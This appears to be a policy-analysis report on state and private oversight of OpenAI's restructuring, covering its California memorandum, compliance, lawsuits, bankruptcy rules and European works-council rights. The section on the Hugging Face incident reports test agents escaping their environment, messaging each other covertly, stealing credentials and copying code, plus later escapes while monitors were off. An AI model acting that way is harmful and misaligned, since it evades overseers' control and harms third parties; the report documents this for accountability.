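Microsoft secured its own terms in the same deal without needing a public representative. According to Fortune (2025), it kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

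### What the California memorandum requires

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the state's terms in a signed memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's non-profit, dated October 27. Delaware's statement of no objection has nearly the same content. The California Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalisation as long as the information from OpenAI was accurate and complete. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

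The non-profit's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the non-profit's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or any material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create new shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
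- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These rights belong to the non-profit, not the state, and last only while the non-profit holds the Class N shares, which its board may give up. Like Delaware's rule on shareholder votes for asset sales, they may also not cover a licence-and-hire deal. Whether they do depends on definitions in the deal documents.

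Other shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. While the non-profit holds 26 per cent of the shares, any removal it votes against would need the support of about 90 per cent of the remaining shares. New share issues will weaken that protection.

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's board may consider only the mission when it decides on safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests or any others. If a test found that a new model could help people make a weapon, and fixing the problem would delay a launch worth $1 billion, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $1 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's directors could not.

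The rule depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Spending less on safety research could be a safety decision or a budget decision, and the memorandum has no test for telling them apart. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee belongs to the non-profit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend the board's meetings and see its papers. The committee can demand safeguards and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee an effective approval right over safety decisions. OpenAI must send that contract to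 the attorney general but has not published it.

These clauses let an attorney general reach a company that charity law would not otherwise cover. The non-profit's directors owe a duty to the mission and to the public, and the state enforces that duty. If the committee approved a dangerous model for the sake of revenue, Bonta could sue the non-profit's directors. He would have to prove their motive, and minutes written by careful lawyers seldom contain evidence of it.

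### Scoring the memorandum on the five powers

Paragraph 19 requires the non-profit to notify the attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission, a cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The headquarters condition protects the state's economy rather than humanity, and the memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue. Paragraph 7 requires the non-profit's approval for a longer list of decisions. If the PBC sold a valuable model without selling itself, for example, the non-profit would have to approve the sale but would not clearly have to notify the attorney general.

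Three weeks is a short time for a review. Robert Cleary, the examiner in the FTX case, needed about two months, and Jennings's review took more than a year. Paragraph 20 partly makes up for this by requiring the notice to include all the material facts and starting the 21 days only when it does. The state can also ask for more information.

The attorney general is less able to investigate when OpenAI has not given notice of a deal. Paragraph 18 of the memorandum lets the attorney general's office meet members of the non-profit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior PBC executives every quarter. OpenAI must help to set the agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The memorandum does not require it to report safety incidents as they happen.

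Paragraph 20 also lets the attorney general hire experts to review a notified deal and requires the non-profit to pay the reasonable cost. The wording closely follows California's hospital law, including the phrase "making the determination". In that law, the determination is the attorney general's decision to allow or refuse the sale, but the memorandum gives him no such power. If Bonta objected to a deal, he would have to persuade the non-profit's board or go to court before it closed.

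| Power | What the state gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| To be notified | 21 days' notice of four kinds of event | Strong but narrow |
| To investigate | Regular meetings, and all material facts about a notified deal | Partial |
| To have advisers paid for | Experts of its choice at the non-profit's expense | Strong for notified deals |
| To be heard | Direct access to directors and executives | Strong for the state, nothing for the public |
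| To block the deal or sue | A right to sue, while the non-profit's board holds the veto | Partial |

The hospital law provides for hearings and the memorandum does not, as the score for hearings reflects. Users, employees and safety researchers have no right to speak before OpenAI changes hands, and Bonta does not have to consult them. A public meeting during the notice period would cost little and make it harder for an attorney general to settle for promises about local jobs.

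Experts would be most useful if OpenAI listed its shares. The company confidentially filed for a public offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). Selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself change control or reduce the Class N rights, so it might not trigger the 21 days' notice or the right to paid experts. *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in May ten other attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to vet OpenAI's filings carefully, partly because state pension funds would probably have to buy the shares. Those attorneys general were protecting pensioners as investors, not the charity's beneficiaries.

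### Compliance in the first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the two states. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met, and four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It saw possible breaches of the other three: the rule on safety decisions, the duty to give the non-profit staff and resources, and the promise of a majority of independent directors. The coalition is a critic, so its harsher judgements need some caution. The eight presumptions are more revealing, because they show that outsiders had no evidence either way on matters as basic as whether the meetings with the attorney general take place.

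The best public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This counts against the claim Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen made to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know why or when the committee asked for the delays, and it may have done so before the recapitalisation.

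OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board. It met this requirement on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. But nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal. The other two can't carry a vote alone, so the non-profit can use its veto only with the support of directors who also owe duties to the PBC.

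There is no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In September the non-profit still had no chief executive, and the people it had hired mostly worked on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum requires the PBC to provide the people and resources that the non-profit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the non-profit's board decides. The non-profit's directors could therefore have demanded a team of engineers, but most of them also sit on the PBC's board.

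The promise about independent directors has a similar flaw, because the PBC's board decides who is independent. Bret Taylor runs Sierra, a company that does business with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. These ties don't prove a breach, but they do suggest that the attorneys general should have kept the decision on independence for themselves or given it to the two directors who sit only on the non-profit's board.

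Critics disagree about whether OpenAI has kept its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses it of removing safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain rates the promise to keep the mission as met. The memorandum refers to the mission in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere might not breach the memorandum.

### The Hugging Face incident

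In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible.

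OpenAI had warnings. On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the Safety and Security Committee was told. If it knew about the June warning and did nothing, the attorneys general could ask whether its members had breached their duty to the mission. If nobody told the committee, its approval right was of little use, because it couldn't veto a test it didn't know about. Its clearest power, to stop a release, did not help either, since the main model was still an internal research version. Its broader power to review how OpenAI develops models covered the tests, but using it would have required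 staff to monitor them.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In August it published a technical report, on the same day as an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI also tightened its test environments, restricted internet access and put the committee in charge of overseeing its own investigation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says that every major AI lab has found the same problem. His claim has some support, because models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organisations' systems, but OpenAI had promised two states that it would put safety first.

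### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Most had no charity-law powers over the company. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Delaware has also served the company with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

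On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In one incident on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

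Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). As of the day after Bonta filed the suit, no court had ruled on his allegations (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

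Bonta has brought two claims, for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither is for breach of the memorandum. He could have made much the same claims against a company that had never been a charity. One reason to choose unfair competition is that he can prove it by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without having to show what its directors were thinking. The choice of claims suggests that the memorandum, though it gives the state a strong position before a deal, is a poor tool for dealing with an accident. Consumer and nuisance law apply once harm has happened.

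Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, each defendant would pay at most $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the judge counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. Any money from the Foundation would come out of charitable funds that Bonta has a duty to protect, so court-ordered changes would suit his two roles better than a large fine.

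### When a non-profit seller goes bankrupt

Since 2005, section 363(d)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code has allowed a bankrupt non-profit to sell property only in accordance with the law that governs such transfers outside bankruptcy. Similar rules apply to reorganisation plans and to transfers of a tax-exempt charity's property to buyers that are not charities. The attorney general of any state where the non-profit is incorporated or does business may appear in court on these questions. A hospital sale that needs the state's consent outside bankruptcy generally needs it in bankruptcy too. These rules are stricter than the rule on customer data in the 23andMe case, which put the burden of proof on objectors.

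Judges can still read the state's power narrowly. The Daughters of Charity hospitals found another investor after Prime withdrew, and Harris attached conditions to that deal as well. The group, renamed Verity Health, went bankrupt in 2018. That December the judge let it sell two hospitals to Santa Clara County free of Harris's conditions. He found that California's hospital law did not cover sales to a public body, and he treated the conditions as an interest in the property that a bankruptcy sale could remove.

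Section 363(d)(1) would probably not apply if OpenAI's PBC went bankrupt and sold its models. The provision excludes commercial businesses, and whether it applies depends on the type of company that is bankrupt, not on who controls it. Delaware law defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation. An attorney general could argue that a company is not commercial in the ordinary sense if a charity controls it and its charter puts the mission above profit on safety matters. The argument looks weak for a company that sells subscriptions and has raised billions of dollars from investors.

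If the non-profit itself went bankrupt, the section would cover its property, meaning its shares in the PBC, including the Class N shares. A buyer who wanted control of OpenAI would then have to satisfy charity law. The non-profit's bankruptcy is unlikely, because creditors can't force a non-profit into bankruptcy as they can a PBC.

It is unclear whether the non-profit's approval rights would survive the PBC's bankruptcy. Judges generally let a bankrupt company's board sell its assets under section 363 without the shareholder vote that state law would require, and they might also let a sale proceed without Class N approval. The non-profit could try to replace the directors, as shareholders usually still can during a case, but a reorganisation plan can cancel every share. The attorneys general might not receive their 21 days' notice either, because the non-profit owes it before consenting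 to a change of control, and a judge could approve a sale that the non-profit had refused. Bonta and Jennings could close this gap by adding a bankruptcy filing to the list of events that require notice.

A state can continue a lawsuit that enforces its safety or consumer laws after a company files for bankruptcy, but it has to collect any money through the bankruptcy case. It can also ask the judge to put conditions on a sale, which may be all it can do in the sale if the developer has no charity in its structure. On October 15, 2026, three days after Character.AI went bankrupt, Delaware joined more than 20 other states in a court filing about the company's safety and privacy practices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). The states want any sale to protect children, personal data and private conversations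 with the chatbots (WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)), but Character.AI does not need their consent to sell, unlike the seller of a non-profit hospital.

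## Campaign groups, former staff and private lawsuits

Attorneys general choose which cases to bring. Other people who objected to OpenAI's plans could try to persuade Bonta and Jennings to act, or try to sue. Anyone can write to an attorney general, but suing requires standing.

The recipient of an open letter or petition is free to ignore it, as when an attorney general leaves a petition unanswered. A creditor in a bankruptcy has more power, because the judge has to consider the creditor's objection. A person with standing to sue has more power still, because a judge must rule on the complaint and the plaintiff can demand documents from the other side.

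Anyone can also lobby an attorney general, whatever their motive. Meta, an OpenAI competitor, told Bonta in December 2024 that the planned conversion could have "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", according to The Markup. Meta argued that other start-ups would have the benefits of non-profit status until they began to make money. Its letter had the same legal weight as one from a charity.

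### What the campaigners wanted

Public Citizen, a consumer campaign group, wrote to Bonta in January 2024, nine months before Jennings asked to review OpenAI's terms. It sent four more letters that year. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that the for-profit business had really been in charge since November 2023, when the board failed to remove Sam Altman. He wanted the states to dissolve the non-profit and give its assets, which he put at well over $30 billion, to other charities.

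In Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, a letter from December 2024, Weissman wrote that he did not trust the non-profit to negotiate because Altman sat on its board and would run the company it was negotiating with. He added that, before anyone had agreed a price, the non-profit appeared to have promised investors that it would give up control.

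More than 50 Californian non-profits, foundations and union bodies made a similar case to Bonta on April 9, 2025, in their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They asked him to investigate with forensic accountants, then sue to halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to organisations fully independent of OpenAI. They wanted any valuation to include the right to control the company and to be at least $97.4 billion, the amount a group led by Elon Musk had offered that February. They modelled their request on the Blue Cross settlement, and the head of the California Endowment, one of the foundations that came out of that settlement, signed the petition.

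Eight days later, a different coalition asked for nearly the opposite in a letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), which argued that no price could make up for losing control. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. Ten former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it. So did Lucian Bebchuk, Oliver Hart, Luigi Zingales and Katharina Pistor, who disagree on many other questions in corporate law.

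This coalition wanted Bonta and Jennings to put 13 questions to OpenAI, including what alternatives the board had considered and who could act if the new company harmed humanity. It asked them to preserve the non-profit's control, the caps on investors' profits and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI. It also asked them to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure the board had its own staff and budget.

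The campaigns disagreed about whether investors and managers had captured the non-profit's board for good. If they had, its control was worth little and the money was better held elsewhere, but if the board could recover, giving up control would be a permanent mistake. An independent charity holding the controlling shares would have addressed both concerns, and Weissman asked for roughly that in Public Citizen's September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*.

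By then OpenAI had offered the non-profit a stake worth $100 billion, partly in return for ending the profit caps. Weissman thought the non-profit should get at least as much as ending the caps added to OpenAI's value. For example, if OpenAI was worth $500 billion without the caps and would have been worth $350 billion with them, the non-profit should get at least $150 billion. The $350 billion figure is invented, because nobody has published an estimate. This minimum is probably too high, since investors who had to hand over the whole gain would have no reason to agree to the change. But outsiders did need an estimate of that gain to judge the offer, and they did not have one.

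### OpenAI's reply

On May 15, 2025, ten days after OpenAI dropped its first plan, its lawyers replied to the petitioners in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). One of the lawyers was William Savitt, who co-wrote *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*.

Much of the lawyers' answer relied on OpenAI's change of plan. The petitioners wanted Bonta to stop a separation that OpenAI was no longer planning, and to value a transfer of control that would no longer happen. The lawyers called Musk's $97.4 billion bid a sham and did not accept it as a guide to value. They also said that the health cases of the 1990s depended on laws that do not cover AI developers. That is true of the hospital rules, but the law protects a charity's assets whatever its business.

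The lawyers replied that the charitable assets OpenAI was accused of diverting were mainly the non-profit's financial interests in the for-profit arm, which the non-profit still held. This doesn't answer the petitioners' complaint that investors had taken over the control that came with those assets. On that complaint, the lawyers pointed to improvements since 2023, such as five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

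A smaller group from Not For Private Gain also responded to the new plan that month, pointing out that PBC directors must by default balance profit against the mission, whoever appoints them (Not For Private Gain, 2025). If the non-profit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The group therefore wanted the PBC's charter to put the mission above everything else. It also wanted the non-profit to be able to dismiss directors and executives, or to enforce the charter some other way.

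### The advisory commission

In April 2025 OpenAI named four outside advisers to a commission on its non-profit: Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper editor who had led an education foundation; Jack Oliver, formerly of the anti-poverty group ONE; and Robert Ross, who used to run the California Endowment. Daniel Zingale, another former executive of the Endowment, convened the commission. The Endowment's current head was among the petitioners, while two of its former leaders were advising OpenAI.

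The commission's job was to advise on the non-profit's charitable work. It had no say over the price, the control rights or whether the deal should go ahead, and did not need to see the deal's terms. It asked many organisations, including every petitioner, for ideas on health, education and public services. In its report that July, it recommended a well-funded non-profit that would involve communities in its work. OpenAI then created a $50 million fund for non-profits, equal to about 0.04 per cent of the value of the stake the non-profit received in October.

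The commission's members had long records of public service, but OpenAI chose them and set their task. They could influence how the non-profit spent its money, which is useful to the groups that receive grants, but they did not represent the public in the deal. OpenAI's lawyers described the commission to Bonta as evidence that the company was listening to civic leaders, which helped OpenAI's case with a regulator who was still deciding whether to object.

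### Requests and results

| Request | Who made it | Result in October 2025 | How much credit the campaign deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the non-profit in control | Not For Private Gain | Granted | Some, shared with the attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit |
| Move the assets to independent charities | Public Citizen, the petitioners | Refused | None |
| Value the assets at $97.4 billion or more | The petitioners | The same non-profit got a stake worth $130 billion | Little, because OpenAI's valuation had risen |
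| Make the mission come first | Not For Private Gain | Granted for safety and security decisions only | Probably some |
| Keep the profit caps | Not For Private Gain | Refused | None |
| Remove directors who compromised the decision | Not For Private Gain | No removals | None |
| Investigate, with full accounts | The petitioners | Both states reviewed the deal but published no accounts | Little, because Bonta had already started |

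The $130 billion is more than the petitioners' minimum in dollars, but a smaller share of OpenAI's value. The minimum was 32 per cent of the roughly $300 billion that OpenAI was reportedly worth at the time, while the non-profit got 26 per cent of $500 billion. The earlier percentage would have given it $162 billion. However, Musk's bid was for everything the non-profit owned, including control, which the non-profit kept.

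OpenAI gave up its first plan 26 days after the petition and 18 days after the first Not For Private Gain letter. Its lawyers credited civic leaders, which is some evidence that the campaigns had an effect, although OpenAI had a reason to flatter those leaders. Musk's lawsuit was also putting pressure on the plan. Two months before the reversal, a federal judge had offered him a quick trial on whether the conversion was lawful.

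The campaigners have a better claim to have drawn attention to the problem early. Public Citizen wrote to Bonta in January and March 2024, and his investigation seems to have begun around April. But Musk sued OpenAI in February, so it is impossible to say which of them got his office's attention.

Of the results, the mission rule for safety decisions looks most like a campaigner's idea, because Not For Private Gain had published a broader version five months earlier. But Bonta and Jennings had their own lawyers, who could easily have seen the same weakness in the PBC form.

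### Who could sue OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or more than $44 million, according to the judge. He withdrew his first suit in June 2024 without explanation, Fortune (2025) reported, and filed another in federal court in California that August. His company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had helped run several of his businesses, later joined him as plaintiffs.

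They made 26 claims and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California to freeze OpenAI's conversion until the trial. She refused on March 4, 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she considered standing separately for each claim the request relied on.

Musk could sue over the charity's purpose because he had given it money. Under the traditional rule, donors to a charitable trust can't enforce it, and the attorney general does so instead. Newer authorities let donors sue, and Gonzalez Rogers followed what she called the modern trend. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and it helps only donors, so a ChatGPT user or a neighbour of a data centre could not have sued on the same basis.

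Neither Musk nor Zilis could sue over self-dealing, meaning deals in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. California law reserves such cases for the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorises, the charity itself, and its current members, directors and officers. Musk and Zilis were only former members. Musk also could not sue personally over OpenAI's alleged pressure on investors not to fund its rivals, because any harm fell on xAI.

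Gonzalez Rogers called the main question a toss-up. Musk had emails about OpenAI's charitable aims but no contract that set conditions on his gifts. She agreed, however, that using the public's money to fund a non-profit's conversion into a for-profit would cause serious and irreparable harm. In January 2026 she sent the question to trial. Musk maintained that his gifts required OpenAI to share its technology openly and remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

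### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge to accept a brief supporting Musk's side as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court, who have no case of their own but offer the judge information or arguments. Delaware's attorney general had already filed an amicus brief. Amici can be heard without standing, but the judge may ignore their brief, and they cannot call witnesses or appeal.

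The former employees, who knew what OpenAI had told its staff, wrote that the non-profit's control was critical to attracting and keeping talented people, and a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. This supported Musk's claim that the promise had mattered. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted the same passages to Bonta as evidence that the for-profit arm set up in 2019 had been a sound idea. Both uses are fair, because the former employees did not object to a for-profit business that the non-profit controlled.

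Former staff often know more about a company's safety practices than any other outsider, but speaking up can be risky. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign unusually strict agreements not to criticise it. Filing a friend-of-the-court brief does not protect former staff against a claim that they have broken such an agreement.

### A verdict on timing

The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted the court to unwind the conversion and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts. Reports of the amount he sought range from $134 billion to more than $180 billion. On May 18, after deliberating for about two hours, a jury of nine found that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected the jury's advisory verdict, but she adopted it.

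Musk had three years to sue. The jurors found that he had known about the conduct he complained of by 2021, but he did not sue until 2024, according to Capital Brief. Under the verdict form, they had to stop once they decided the claims were late. They therefore did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether Microsoft had helped it, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

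The short deadline makes it harder for private parties to enforce a charity's purpose. A donor may be unable to show any harm at the first sign of change, but can lose the right to sue by waiting to see what happens. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a case, which is one more reason the public depends on that office.

The trial did make public evidence that a petition could not have compelled, including sworn testimony from Zico Kolter and Bret Taylor about the non-profit's role.

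Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Normally he must wait until the judge has dealt with all his claims, and several about competition remain. On May 19 he asked her for an early final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. By August 10 she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal, though the article is mainly about a separate Texas lawsuit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone.

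On July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. According to MLex (2026), his task covers every claim without a final judgment. That appears to include the charity claims, so Musk and OpenAI could settle them privately, without an appeals court deciding whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Nobody in the negotiations would be responsible for representing the charity's beneficiaries.

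### Suing in the state's name

Musk also asked Bonta for permission to sue on California's behalf. A private person with this permission, called a relator, normally pays for the case, and the attorney general can supervise it or take it over. As a relator, Musk could have brought the self-dealing claim that he lost for lack of standing.

When Bonta did not respond, Musk named him as a defendant. Bonta's office refused the request on April 14, 2025. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the lawsuit did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, and that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for his own use, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI told the judge about the refusal the next day. In June, Noble declined to reconsider,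 saying no law provided for it (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025)).

The refusal was reasonable, because Musk had tried to buy the assets he wanted to protect two months earlier and owned a competitor. But the same discretion would let an attorney general turn away a group with no conflict of interest, for instance because a lawsuit might upset a large employer. The petitioners would have been far better candidates than Musk, but they asked Bonta to sue and did not ask to sue on his behalf, and few of them could have paid for years of litigation against OpenAI.

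### Paying outsiders to take part

California already pays private groups to take part in some corporate deals. The state's Public Utilities Commission sets prices for electricity, gas, water and some telephone services, and a company generally needs its approval to take control of a utility. Since the 1980s, groups that represent households and small businesses have been able to claim their costs for taking part in these cases. The system is called intervenor compensation, and it works in stages:

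1. The group gives notice that it intends to claim, usually within 30 days of the first procedural meeting. It must show that taking part would cause significant financial hardship, for instance because each member has far less at stake than the case would cost.
2. It takes part in the case, with its own lawyers and experts.
3. After the commission's decision, it has 60 days to claim its costs at market rates.
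4. The commission pays only for work that made a "substantial contribution" to a decision, such as an argument that it adopted at least in part.
5. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

Suppose a group spends 600 hours on a merger at $500 an hour, for a total of $300,000. If the commission finds that half the work contributed to its decision, the group receives $150,000, or 1.5 cents for each of 10 million customers.

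When AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011, the commission opened an investigation and consumer groups took part, but AT&T abandoned the deal before the commission could rule on it. The commission awarded the groups their costs anyway. AT&T objected that the groups could not have contributed to a decision because the commission never made one. A state appeals court threw out the first awards in 2016 because the commission had not connected the groups' work to any order. The commission then connected the work to procedural orders it had issued during the investigation, and the court upheld the new awards in 2018. Groups can therefore recover their costs when a deal collapses, but they may have to wait years.

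Companies complain that customers must fund campaigners they did not choose and may disagree with. That is true, though customers also pay for the utility's own lawyers through their bills. A more serious criticism is that the commission both judges the groups' work and decides what they earn, which gives groups that depend on these awards a reason to make arguments the commission is likely to accept and to avoid attacking it. Because the money arrives at the end, the system also favours established organisations that can afford to wait.

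The petitioners in the OpenAI case could not have used the scheme, because the commission does not regulate AI developers. Under Bonta's memorandum, the non-profit pays only for the state's own experts. Paying outside groups would also require an official proceeding in which they had a right to take part. Bonta and Jennings held no such proceeding before agreeing to OpenAI's recapitalisation.

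## Employees: information, paid experts and bargaining power

Several European countries give employees a legal right to be consulted on a deal, with help from experts whom the company pays. The petitioners in the OpenAI case had no such right. Consultation gives staff information and a hearing before managers decide. Employees can also sit on a company's board, which gives them a vote along with a director's duties to the company. They can threaten to leave too, which requires no special right but worries managers only if the people leaving are hard to replace.

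### Germany

Employees in any German business with at least five staff can elect a works council to deal with management, but the law does not require them to, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. If they have not elected one by the time a buyer appears, they may not have time to do so before the deal closes.

In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the works council appoints a finance (or economic) committee of three to seven employees. Section 106 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, requires management to tell this committee about any takeover that would transfer control of the company. Management must hand over documents about the buyer, its plans for the business and the consequences for staff, and must do the same for potential buyers during an auction. In a company without a finance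 committee, the works council gets the information.

German employees can therefore learn about bidders before a winner is chosen, whereas in Character.AI's case objections to the sale were due six days before the bids. But German managers can withhold information if sharing it would endanger trade secrets, and an AI developer could use that exception for its training methods or security. If the two sides disagree about whether the committee has received enough information, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

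Section 111 requires companies with more than 20 employees to consult the works council about changes such as closing a department, merging it with another or changing the organisation in an important way, if they could seriously harm staff. Such changes often follow a takeover, but a sale of shares does not count by itself. In companies with more than 300 employees, the council can also hire a consultant, whom the employer pays.

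The works council cannot veto the change, but it can get compensation for employees harmed by it. If the council and management can't agree on a compensation plan, the conciliation committee can impose one that the company can afford. If management goes ahead without trying to reach an agreement on the change itself, employees who lose their jobs as a result can sue for compensation.

These rules suit established manufacturers better than AI developers. A company generally can't have a compensation plan imposed on it in its first four years, and many AI developers are younger than that. Since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess its employer's use of AI. That helps the council judge software that monitors staff, but it doesn't entitle it to an engineer who can judge whether a buyer would keep a model's safeguards.

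### The Netherlands

Dutch employees have the strongest rights of the four European countries discussed here. Every business with at least 50 employees must set up a works council (Sdu's *Essentials of the Dutch Works Council Act*). Under SER's *Works Councils Act* (2023), an English translation from the Dutch government's economic advisory council, a transfer of control goes through these steps:

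1. Management sends the council its proposed decision, with its reasons and the expected effects on staff, while the council's advice can still make a difference.
2. The two sides meet at least once, and the council gives its advice.
3. Management decides, and explains in writing if it has rejected any of the advice.
4. If it has, it must wait a month before carrying out the decision.
5. During that month, the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist section of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

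The employer pays the reasonable cost of the works council's experts and lawsuits if the council tells the employer the cost beforehand. If the council loses a lawsuit, a court can't order it to pay the employer's legal costs. A Dutch bidder must also consult its own works council, so a deal can involve two councils, according to van het Kaar and Cremers.

The Enterprise Chamber asks whether management could reasonably have made the decision after weighing the interests involved, not whether the deal is a good one. If the decision fails that test, the court can order management to withdraw it and reverse its effects, but can't take away rights that others have acquired. Once a buyer owns the shares, the court may be unable to undo the sale, so a council that objects should seek an emergency order before closing.

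Careful employers usually face little risk from an appeal. Van Doorne's *An analysis of five years of Enterprise Chamber case law* (2025), which covers appeals between 2020 and 2024, advises managers to prepare their reasons well, involve the council early and answer its objections. If they do, the court reviews the decision only lightly.

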